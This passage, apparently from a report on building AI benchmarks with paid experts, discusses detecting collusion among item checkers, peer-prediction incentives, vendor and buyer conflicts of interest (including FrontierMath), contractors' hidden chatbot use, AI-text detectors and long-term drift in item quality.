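KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, distinguish collusion to change a result from collusion to avoid work. Sellers who push up the ratings of their own products are an example of the first. In the second, one person does the task, the others copy the answers with small changes, and everyone gets paid. The name "non-adversarial" is slightly misleading for this second kind because the copying is deliberate, even though the copiers don't care how the ratings come out.

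Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor who had worked on models for several companies and sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training. This person acted alone, and comparing workers' answers would show only that one of them often disagreed with the others.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues obtained ratings of 20 products by 123 people from an e-commerce company. Thirty-six of the raters (29%) later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. The sample contains more collusion than usual, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how common collusion is. On one product, three members of a group gave ratings of 4, 6 and 4 out of 10, while two independent raters gave 8 and 2. The collusion moved the average rating by 5% or more on at least half of the products, and by 18% on one.

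KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' detection method subtracts each product's average rating, so that two people don't look alike just because both rated a popular product highly. It then measures the cosine similarity between each pair's adjusted ratings and flags any pair above 0.85. The method found 95% of the known colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged hadn't admitted to colluding, though some of them may have been lying. When the researchers counted each detected group as a single rater, the typical error in a product's average fell to 0.7%.

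Song, Liu and Zhang point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most methods for inferring the right label from several workers assume that the workers are independent. Correcting for copied answers matters for any laboratory that takes a majority vote, since five copies of one opinion would otherwise count as five opinions.

This method of detecting collusion suits tasks that ask for opinions. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that on tasks with right answers, it may flag people who agree because they are both correct. Item checkers are supposed to agree for that reason, so the method could flag honest ones.

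### A test for suspicious pairs

For checkers, the laboratory needs to know how often an honest pair would agree. In the running example, two careful checkers agree on 74.5% of items. Over 100 shared items the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.745 × 0.255), or 4.36, so a pair that agrees on 95 lies

(95 − 74.5) / 4.36 = 4.7

standard deviations above the average.

If the laboratory had suspected this pair beforehand, 3 standard deviations would be strong evidence. But 200 checkers form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, and about 27 honest pairs would pass 3 by luck. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the laboratory can allow each pair a chance of only 0.05 / 19,900, or about 1 in 400,000. That puts the threshold at about 4.6, which the pair with 95 agreements only just passes. (The bell curve is a rough guide so far from the average. An exact calculation puts the threshold at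 93 agreements.)

Copying is much harder to detect when a pair does it only some of the time. A pair that copies half of its verdicts and judges the rest honestly will agree on about 87% of items, only 2.9 standard deviations above the average. With 300 shared items, the expected gap would be 5.1 standard deviations.

Few pairs of checkers share that many items. If a laboratory sends each of 2,000 items to two checkers picked at random from 200, the average pair shares a tenth of an item. Having all 200 judge a common set of 100 items would cost $200,000 at $10 a check. Testing only the pairs that happen to share a lot of work is cheaper and also lowers the threshold, to about 3.1 with 50 such pairs.

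Honest experts can fail this test because they are very accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Two people who are each right 97.5% of the time will agree on 95% of items without communicating. Two checkers who are each right 85% of the time will also agree on 95% of items if they share five-sixths of their mistakes, which is quite possible for two chemists who learned the same wrong rule in the same research group.

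The laboratory can correct for skill. If gold items show that two checkers are right with probabilities p and q, they should agree on pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of items, and the test can use that figure in place of 74.5%. Shared training is a bigger problem because it produces the same wrong answers as copying. The laboratory should therefore question flagged checkers before dismissing them. It can ask both to explain a few verdicts on separate calls, or give them a fresh batch when they can't confer. Copiers will then agree less often, while checkers with the same training will keep making the same mistakes.

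### Coordinating without speaking

Checkers can also coordinate their answers without communicating. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played 861 games.

The players played children on Halloween. Each group visited a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown couldn't check the claims, and set each player's pay by comparing them.

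The first version paid each player by comparing their claim with that of one other player, chosen at random. Two claims of M&M's earned $1.50 each and two claims of gummy bears earned $1.20 each, while a mismatch earned 10 or 30 cents. If the others were honest, a player could expect to earn the most by being honest too. For example, a player holding M&M's could expect $0.92 for saying so and $0.67 for lying. But everyone could earn $1.50 every time by always claiming M&M's.

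Players stayed in the same groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus the average reward per round.

| Version | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that settled on an empty pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all M&M's) | About 5% |
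| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% (three against one) | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% (all M&M's) | None |

In the second version, both empty patterns paid the same, but players worked out that gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55%, and some wrote afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on them. The third and fourth versions made identical claims unattractive. Players mostly stopped making them but didn't become honest, and many seemed to be experimenting or answering at random.

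In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds told the truth in every round. In the first, third and fourth versions, 15% to 20% of players were truthful in every round.

The comparison favours flat pay, though, because honesty took the players almost no effort. They only had to report the sweet on the screen, whereas a checker may need hours to form an opinion. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing tasks in which honesty takes more effort, with new groups in each round. A later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), makes the same two criticisms and adds that the simple game made coordination very easy. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that the result may partly reflect the number of equilibria. That is plausible, but the fourth version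 shows that it isn't enough to pay badly for the obvious empty patterns.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Jurca and colleagues found that a bonus based on other workers' answers corrected systematic biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. In *Truth by Consensus* (2024), Camera, Garratt and Monnet showed 120 students a picture of a coin and had them report heads or tails, with the majority's report becoming the official result. When students gained only by agreeing, the majority reported the coin correctly every time. In some later rounds, most of a group stood to earn $5 more if the official result was false, and the majority then told the truth only 25% of the time. That fell to 11% when students could also earn $1 for siding with the majority. Every student played the rounds without the $1 first, so some of the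 drop could be due to practice.

Honest students always matched because the coin was the same for everyone, but honest players kept missing out on money because their sweets often differed. Checkers are more like the players with sweets, because careful people disagree about hard items. They also resemble the students in the later rounds if their employer earns more when they approve items.

A laboratory that uses peer comparison should often change which checkers it compares with each other, and never show checkers what others have reported. It should tell them little about the scoring beyond what they need to understand their pay.

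### Defences and their costs

If the laboratory picks checkers at random and hides the names, a writer gains little from having one friend among 200 checkers. The friend will check about one item in 200, so an arrangement worth $513 when the friend is the checker is worth only about $2.57 an item on average. In a narrow specialism with five checkers, the average rises to about $103, and hiding the names won't help much because five specialists can recognise each other's work. The laboratory may have to use a checker from a neighbouring field, who will be slower and make more mistakes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a similar defence in the ESP game, which matched players at random for each picture and banned certain words, making it harder to agree on an answer in advance. A laboratory could likewise refuse to count an objection that doesn't name a particular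 step.

If writers and checkers are kept in separate pools, two people can't trade approvals. But the project then needs more experts, and the best writers, who are often also the best checkers, can do only one of the jobs. A smaller project can let people do both, as long as no two people check each other's items. This rule prevents direct swaps, though three people can still approve each other's items in a circle.

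Holding back part of a checker's pay deters collusion in much the same way as a large fine, which few contractors would accept. A checker who does 20 checks a week at $200 each earns $4,000. If the laboratory holds back 10% of each week's pay for eight weeks, it will owe the checker $3,200 at any time after the first eight weeks. An honest checker is in effect lending the laboratory that money and trusting it to judge any accusation fairly. The laboratory should state the release date in the contract and let someone outside the project hear appeals, or it will lose checkers who have other offers.

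Hidden gold items catch checkers who approve everything, but a group that shares information can identify them. Suppose ten of the 200 checkers keep a shared list of the items they receive. If an ordinary item goes to two checkers at random, the chance that both belong to the group is about 0.2%. A gold item that the laboratory sends to everyone will appear on the list ten times. Retiring each gold item after a few uses prevents this, but if three experts charge $200 each to confirm an item and the laboratory uses it five times, each use costs $120.

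A vendor can ask applicants for an identity document and a live video of their face. This makes duplicate accounts harder to open, but someone can still rent out a verified account. To catch that, vendors have to keep checking identities after sign-up.

How far platforms may go in monitoring workers is now in dispute. In October 2026, noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announced five complaints under EU data protection law against Scale AI, which runs the Outlier platform. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports allegations that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Workers also send identity documents and face videos to an outside company, and the complaints describe these checks as invasive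 and repeated without explanation. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, no regulator had found that Scale AI broke the law.

One identity check at hiring and another before a large payment would catch most duplicate accounts. Recording every keystroke might catch a few more, but it would burden the honest majority, and specialists with other work are the most likely to refuse it.

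### When the vendor gains from weak work

Random assignment protects the laboratory only if someone neutral does the assigning. Often the vendor does it, and the vendor also hires the checkers, can drop them, and earns money on every item they pass. Checkers can feel pressure to pass items even if nobody asks them to, because they can see that frequent rejections slow delivery.

Vendors police their contractors. Cox describes internal documents from projects for OpenAI, some with more than 10,000 contractors, in which contractors review other contractors' work and look for signs of AI use. The reviewers must not reveal what made them suspicious, since that would teach people how to hide it. Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Contractors also post doubtful examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether they look AI-generated. This is ordinary help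 between colleagues, but it makes their verdicts less independent, and a pair that takes its answers from the same channel could easily fail the agreement test.

In most of these cases, people broke the rules alone. Public reporting from 2025 and 2026 contains much less evidence of organised rings or of vendors knowingly passing bad items. This is only slightly reassuring, because a successful ring leaves few traces and a vendor has little reason to publicise one.

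The laboratory can discourage the vendor from passing bad items by auditing a random sample itself and applying the result to the whole batch. Suppose it pays $1,000 an item, of which the vendor keeps $300 after paying its writers and checkers, and that it audits 5% of items and catches 80% of the faults in them. If it withholds payment only for the faulty items it finds, the vendor loses an average of $40 on each bad item ($1,000 × 0.05 × 0.8) and still makes $260. If it instead cuts the total fee by the percentage of audited items that failed, each bad item reduces the fee by an average of $800, leaving the vendor with a $500 loss. The vendor will want protection from an unlucky sample, so the audit has to be reasonably large. The laboratory also shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as a fault, because it saves money whenever an item fails.

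### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The buyer can have a conflict of interest too, especially when it pays for a public test of its own models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

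Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admits that it should have done so more systematically. It did need OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but didn't at first disclose who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

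None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and commissioning a test is legitimate. But a company that has the answers could use them to improve its score, and its competitors couldn't. Contributors might also have refused the work or charged more if they had known who would own the problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part. For the 50 held-out problems, OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This is only a partial safeguard, because a company with the statements can hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI went further with the hardest tier by withholding some of the statements too. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 and their solutions to itself.

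Outsiders can use a held-out set to look for an unfair advantage. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems, including five of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. But with so few problems solved, chance alone would put five or more of the eight in the held-out set about 18% of the time.

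The comparison is clearer with larger sets, but still not very precise. If a model solves about half of the problems, comparing its scores on 50 held-out problems and 250 others will reliably reveal only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more. The held-out problems also have to be as hard as the rest, which the organisers can arrange by choosing them at random or check by comparing competitors' scores on both sets.

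## Handling items written with AI help

Two writers who have never met can submit almost the same item because both asked the same chatbot for ideas. Each may think of the chatbot as an ordinary tool, like a search engine. The laboratory still has a problem, because it is paying experts to write questions that models can't answer, and a chatbot may be writing them instead.

### Why pay per item invites AI use

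A writer paid per item keeps all the time a chatbot saves, while one paid by the hour gains little by finishing early. The careful writer in the earlier example spends six hours on an item and has a 51% chance of a $600 joint bonus, so the expected bonus is $51 an hour. If a chatbot cuts the work to four hours without making the item worse, that rises to $76.50 an hour. Someone who pastes in whatever the chatbot produces might spend 20 minutes on an item and have a 5% chance of the bonus, which comes to $90 an hour.

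A cap of five submissions a week changes how the three ways of working rank by profit. If these writers could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, the unaided writer makes $330 a week more than the same hours would pay there, the writer who pastes chatbot output makes $83 more, and the writer who uses a chatbot carefully makes $730 more. So a good contract can make pasting unattractive, but it also makes careful use of AI the most profitable way to work, and the laboratory has to decide whether that is acceptable.

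### How common it is

The first good estimate of how often crowd workers use AI dates from June 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector for this task. It classed 21 of the 46 workers' summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) when set to flag only near-certain cases. Keystroke records gave these results some support, since the detector classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Because the sample was small, even the lower estimate has a wide margin of error, from 20% to 45%.

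A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI when the instructions didn't mention it. They then assigned another 720 workers at random to nine versions of the task, which combined different requests with obstacles to copying. These are the estimated shares of AI use:

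| What the instructions asked | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| To use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Explicitly asking people not to use AI, combined with an obstacle to using it, nearly halved AI use, while a polite hint about using their own words did very little alone. These obstacles would probably work less well now, because models can read images and some can operate a browser. Chatbots are also very well suited to summarising abstracts, so the rate of AI use among specialists writing hard questions could be quite different.

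More recent evidence relies on what people noticed or admitted. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI-written responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. Researchers who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer the survey, so 44% may overstate how many have seen it. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself.)

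*Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the vendor Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them using AI to rate the output of AI models. Time tracking suits hourly work, where the main worry is padded hours. It is less useful for work paid by the item, and it won't detect a chatbot used on the contractor's phone.

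### What AI-written items do to a test

In the 2023 follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords from the abstract, compared with 31% for human ones. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27% for human summaries. That doesn't matter to a reader who wants one good summary, but a laboratory that hires 20 physicists is paying for 20 people's ideas. If they all ask the same chatbot for a hard problem about fluids, the laboratory may get 20 similar problems, such as variations on the flow past a sphere.

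Wrong answer keys are more dangerous, because a chatbot can write as fluent a solution for a wrong answer as for a right one. The model-failure test then raises the share of wrong keys, as it does with human writers' mistakes. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 items and gets 90% of the keys right. The tested models solve 95% of the items with correct keys and make the same mistake as the chatbot on 30% of the rest. The test passes 45 items with correct keys and 70 with wrong keys.

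The shared mistakes distort scores when a laboratory buys items without a model-failure test, for instance to get a fairer ranking. All 1,000 items then go into the benchmark, including the 30 on which the chatbot and the tested models give the same wrong answer. Those models gain three percentage points for their wrong answers, while a better model that answers the 30 items correctly loses three. Filtered items can cause the same problem later if a new model shares the chatbot's errors.

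A writer who pastes an unpublished item into a public chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it. The company may store the text and, depending on the account's settings, train on it. If the company also makes one of the models the benchmark is meant to measure, outsiders cannot easily tell whether training on leaked items inflated that model's later scores. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, Grammarly and AI detectors. Checking an item with an online detector also sends it to an outside company.

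### What detectors catch

AI-text detectors have improved a great deal since 2023. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. None missed more than 0.7% of the passages that a model wrote from a basic prompt. When the researchers gave models five samples of an author's work and asked for an imitation, the detectors missed an average of 38 of the 297 imitations (13%), and about 26% of those in scientific writing.

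Epoch AI counted a passage as caught only if the detector labelled it "AI". Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed" instead, so a lab that followed up those verdicts would miss fewer AI-written passages. The detectors made fewer mistakes on human writing. According to the news site The Decoder, that part of the test used 495 passages by 99 authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

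Even a low false-alarm rate matters if few writers cheat. Suppose a detector catches 74% of AI-written items and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 300 of 1,000 items are AI-written, the detector flags 222 of them and 7 human-written ones. If only 50 are AI-written, it flags 37 of them and about 10 human-written ones, so roughly one flag in five is wrong.

Test items are also hard for a detector to judge. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which the same three products were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and the question about the club meeting has only about 30. If a writer takes the idea and the answer from a chatbot but writes the question in their own words, there is no AI-written prose to detect.

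Most researchers in the 2026 survey relied on their own judgement to detect AI use. Of the 44 who had seen it, 28 mentioned an AI-like style, 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work, and only five had used a detector. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that fast work is a reasonable ground for exclusion whether or not the writer used AI, because it usually means low effort. For a $600 item, the laboratory would learn more from a ten-minute call with the writer. A writer who understands the item can explain why the tempting answer is wrong and solve the item again with one condition changed.

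### Agreement that a model can't explain

Writing style can't reveal AI use when workers submit only verdicts, because a verdict such as "sound" reads the same whoever chose it. Comparing workers' verdicts with each other may not reveal a chatbot either. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced human annotators one at a time with a language model and measured how much the group's agreement changed. The model was statistically equivalent to a person for film ratings, but the researchers couldn't establish equivalence for judgements of political claims.

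Checkers who copy the same model will agree with each other for the wrong reason, and peer prediction can reward them for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a version that pays only for agreement beyond what a model's own answers would produce. The buyer first asks a model for its verdict on each item. The scoring then works like correlated agreement, but it compares items only with others on which the model gave the same verdict. For each model verdict k and each pair of checkers' verdicts h and l, the buyer calculates

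Δₕₗₖ = P(first says h and second says l | k) − P(first says h | k) × P(second says l | k).

The first checker's score is

S(rᵢ, rⱼ on the same item) − S(rᵢ on that item, rⱼ on another item),

where S is 1 if the pair's entry is positive and 0 otherwise, as before, and the model said k about both items. The buyer averages the result over all the model's verdicts, weighted by how often each occurs.

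The running example shows the effect. As before, 80% of items are sound and careful checkers are right 85% of the time. Suppose a chatbot judges items correctly 70% of the time and always gives the same verdict on the same item. The mean scores are then:

| What the two checkers do | Ordinary peer comparison | After accounting for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 0.157 | 0.140 |
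| Both copy the chatbot | 0.471 | 0 |
| One is careful, the other copies | 0.090 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, two people who copy a mediocre chatbot earn three times as much as two careful checkers. If the buyer instead compares reports only among items that got the same verdict from the chatbot, the copiers' reports never vary, so they can't agree more often than chance. Careful checkers also score slightly lower, because the chatbot's verdict predicts part of what they find. To cover $10 worth of their effort, the buyer has to pay about $72 a point instead of $64.

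Real chatbots are less consistent. If each run departs from the chatbot's usual verdict 10% of the time, the buyer's run no longer accounts for everything the copiers have in common. Two copiers then average 0.113, and two careful checkers average 0.146. But copying takes no effort, so the buyer would have to pay about $300 a point before two careful checkers were better off than two copiers. One copier among careful colleagues averages only 0.027, so the method is better at stopping the first person from cheating than at breaking up a group who all cheat.

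Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers any way of mixing honest judgement with a model's output, but it requires the buyer's sample to account for nearly all of the connection between a copied answer and the truth, and between one copied answer and another. The weaker one covers people who, on each item, either report honestly or submit a copied or random answer without looking. It requires only that, once the buyer knows the model's answer, two honest reports are more closely related than two copied reports, or than an honest report and a copied one.

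Both proofs also assume that items are alike beforehand and that people's mistakes are independent of the model's. The second assumption is less likely to hold for hard items, since a good trap may fool both experts and models.

The researchers used five models to test the conditions on ratings of offensive comments and on people's preferences between chatbot responses. The strong condition generally failed. The weak one held in almost every case, as long as the buyer sampled the same model the cheats used. It failed on the preference data when everyone used GPT-4, where copied answers had more in common than human ones.

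To test detection, they replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats who copied a model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat (0.5 is no better than guessing). On the preference data with GPT-4 cheats, accounting for the model raised the average AUC from 0.70 to 0.85. On the other data the gain was only 0.01 or 0.02. Some older methods did better when cheats were rare or used different models, because the cheats then stood out from the other workers.

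An AUC of 0.85 means that a cheat outscores an honest worker 15% of the time, which is far too often to dismiss people automatically based on the score. It would be more useful for deciding whose work to spot-check. A laboratory that doesn't know which chatbot people use can calculate the score against several and take the lowest. It may not need to run the model on every question, since half of them were usually enough for the score to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

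Can it work for written items? Zhang and colleagues tried an extension to written text, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers recording whether it praised, criticised or ignored things such as novelty and experimental design. If z is the list of numbers for a review that the buyer generated with a model, and v the list for a reviewer, the method calculates

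v′ = v − (v · z / |z|²) z,

which removes the part of v that points in the same direction as z. It then compares what remains of two reviewers' lists by cosine similarity. This separated simulated cheats from real reviewers better than comparing the full lists, but the proofs don't cover it.

The method still requires two people to review the same thing. A laboratory could use it for checkers' written reviews of an item, but not for the items themselves, because no two writers produce the same item. Penalising an item for resembling a model's draft is a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues scored reviews by how little they resembled the model's, the results were erratic, and random nonsense can look very original.

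Blind solving already does something similar for answer keys. If an item has passed the model-failure test, its key differs from the tested models' answers. A solver who copies one of those models will therefore almost always disagree with the key, while an expert who matches the key has supplied something the models didn't. The writer and the solver can still agree on a wrong key if they both rely on a chatbot that wasn't in the test, so the laboratory should test items on the chatbots that its contractors are most likely to use.

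### When help makes better questions

Some kinds of AI help get the laboratory more of the questions it wants. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave question writers a *generative annotation assistant*, a model that suggests questions for a person to accept, edit or ignore. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote questions about Wikipedia passages in twenty versions of the task, and the researchers collected 2,000 validated questions from each. In the versions where writers tried to fool a model, they earned a bonus for each question that fooled it and that other workers confirmed as valid.

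The assistant could put forward the questions it considered most natural, or those that the target model answered worst. In some versions it suggested an answer as well. These results are for an assistant trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier models:

| Help given | Median time per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Time per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
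| None | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Questions the model answered worst | 64 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| Natural questions, with answers | 39 seconds | 5.6% | 16 minutes |
| Questions the model answered worst, with answers | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

The best version cut the time per success by 86%, mostly by raising the success rate, since suggested questions without answers often didn't make people any faster. Choosing suggestions that the model got wrong "irrespective of correctness" must have brought in plenty of bad ones, for the same reason that the model-failure test does. The method worked because people could reject the bad suggestions and others validated the result.

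Questions written with an assistant were less useful as training data outside the task. Bartolo and colleagues trained models on each set of questions and tested them on a broad collection of other reading-comprehension data. The model trained on unassisted questions written to fool a model scored 58.8. The models trained on the 15 sets written with both an assistant and a model to fool all scored lower, between 54.5 and 58.4, although several did better on the hardest adversarial tests. Less variety in the questions could explain this, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The assistant and the model to fool were also small by current standards. A current chatbot would write much better questions, but a current target model would be much harder to fool.

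### When help changes the answer key

Suggestions had a quite different effect in a labelling experiment. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators to label themes, such as New Yorkers' reasons for getting vaccinated, in quotes from community conversations. Five people judged each quote, and the majority decided which labels to keep. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, while others worked without suggestions.

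The majority of people working alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, even in a group that knew they came from AI. Assisted annotators felt more confident but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds a quote with GPT-4's suggestions compared with 54 without. (They also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time.)

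The researchers then used the majority's labels as an answer key and graded GPT-4 against it. On the F1 scale, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the key from people working alone and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model had changed. GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unassisted people, so taking suggestions from a different company's model wouldn't necessarily protect a benchmark.

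These labels were matters of interpretation, and the annotators weren't specialists. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions better, and a mathematician can at least check one by redoing the calculation. Still, the two experiments offered different financial incentives. Bartolo's writers earned a bonus only if their question passed a test that the assistant couldn't pass for them. Schroeder's annotators had no bonus for being right, so they lost no money by accepting a plausible suggestion.

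A laboratory can therefore let a model help with the question but not with the first version of the answer. The writer records an answer key before the model attempts the item and looks for mistakes in the solution. The writer can still change the key afterwards, but has to say which step was wrong. Blind solvers shouldn't see the model's answer until they have recorded their own.

### A ban, disclosure or a supplied tool

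Researchers don't agree on when crowdworkers may use AI. Of the 120 who gave Velutharambath and colleagues their views, 14 said never. About half accepted it in some situations, most often for correcting grammar, and a third accepted unrestricted use in studies of AI use or of how people work with AI. A laboratory's choice depends partly on what it is buying and partly on what each policy gives contractors a financial reason to hide.

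Consider again the careful writer whose chatbot saves two hours, worth $80, on each item. Suppose the laboratory discovers hidden use 5% of the time and responds by ending the contract. By the same reasoning as for skipped checks, the future work at stake has to be worth at least 20 times the gain from hiding:

| Policy | Gain from hiding AI use, per item | Future work at stake needed to deter it |
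|---|---|---|
| Ban | $80 | $1,600, or 25 items |
| Disclosure, with $20 deducted for extra checking | $20 | $400, or 4 items |
| Supplied tool that is half an hour slower than the writer's own | $20 | $400, or 4 items |

The number of items depends on the surplus a writer makes by obeying the rule, which is $66 an item under a ban on AI and $126 under either of the other policies. With a limit of five submissions a week, a ban works only on writers who expect at least five more weeks of work. If the laboratory detects 1% of hidden use, it works only on writers who expect more than 24 more weeks of work.

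A ban that the laboratory can't enforce also makes honest writers more likely to leave for other work, because they earn $51 an hour while those who break the ban earn $76.50. Forbidding grammar tools is especially hard on a chemist who knows the subject well but writes awkward English. Telling people not to use AI may also make their work worse. In the 2023 follow-up, an explicit request not to use it lowered the share of keywords even in summaries that the detector classed as human.

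Writers are more likely to disclose AI use if they lose little by doing so. An $80 deduction would give them as much reason to hide it as a ban does, and a rule that sends every disclosed item to a hostile reviewer could have the same effect. Some people will conceal AI use regardless. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers through strong clues, such as impossibly fast work or text copied from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. Some had been told not to use AI, which gave them a reason to lie, but disclosure alone isn't a reliable record of AI use.

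If the laboratory supplies the AI tool, it has a record of how writers used it and doesn't have to rely on them to report it. The log shows which ideas a writer tried and where the answer key came from. If the model runs on the laboratory's own systems, unpublished items also stay there. Recording requests to one tool is much less intrusive than recording everything on a contractor's screen. Writers can still use their own chatbot, so the supplied tool has to be good enough that switching isn't worth the risk.

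The log also lets the laboratory pay for what the writer added. The laboratory can give the same tool the same brief 20 times without a writer. If several of the results are essentially the item the writer submitted, the laboratory has no reason to pay an expert's fee for it. If none is similar, it matters much less that the writer used the tool to tidy the wording.

A ban on AI help makes more sense for blind solvers, because the laboratory is paying for an opinion that doesn't depend on a model's. The ban will be hard to enforce, but the laboratory can look for solvers whose mistakes match a chatbot's and ask them to work through an item on a call. Writers can use the supplied tool, and if they need AI help that it can't provide, they can use another tool and disclose it.

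## Keeping effort and variety up over a long project

Writers who do careful work in the first month of a project may be sending in weaker items by the sixth. *Drift* is a gradual change in effort, difficulty or variety over a project, and it can have four causes. Writers get tired or bored. They learn the minimum that reviewers will accept and do no more. They find one trick that defeats the model and keep using it. Or they work as before, but the laboratory switches to a stronger test model and fewer of their items defeat it.

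A week off might help a tired writer, but it won't give new ideas to someone who has relied on the same trick for months. If questions stop being difficult because the model has improved, a laboratory that blames its writers may dismiss good people.

### Do workers get worse with time?

The best evidence on fatigue is reassuring, although it comes from much simpler work. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed millions of short tasks on Mechanical Turk. Some workers described pictures over a period of nine months, and others wrote or checked questions about pictures over three. These are the averages for people who completed at least 100 tasks:

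| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Different word pairs at the start | Different word pairs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 97.9% | 96.6% | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% | 60.7% | 54.0% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% | – | – |

The last two columns show the number of different two-word sequences in a worker's text divided by the total number, so a lower figure means more repetition. Accuracy hardly changed, while variety fell a little. The checkers also became about 25% faster without making more mistakes.

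Hata and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the people describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions did slip into writing the same generic sentences for almost every picture. Those sentences were still true, so checking only for accuracy would have missed the change.

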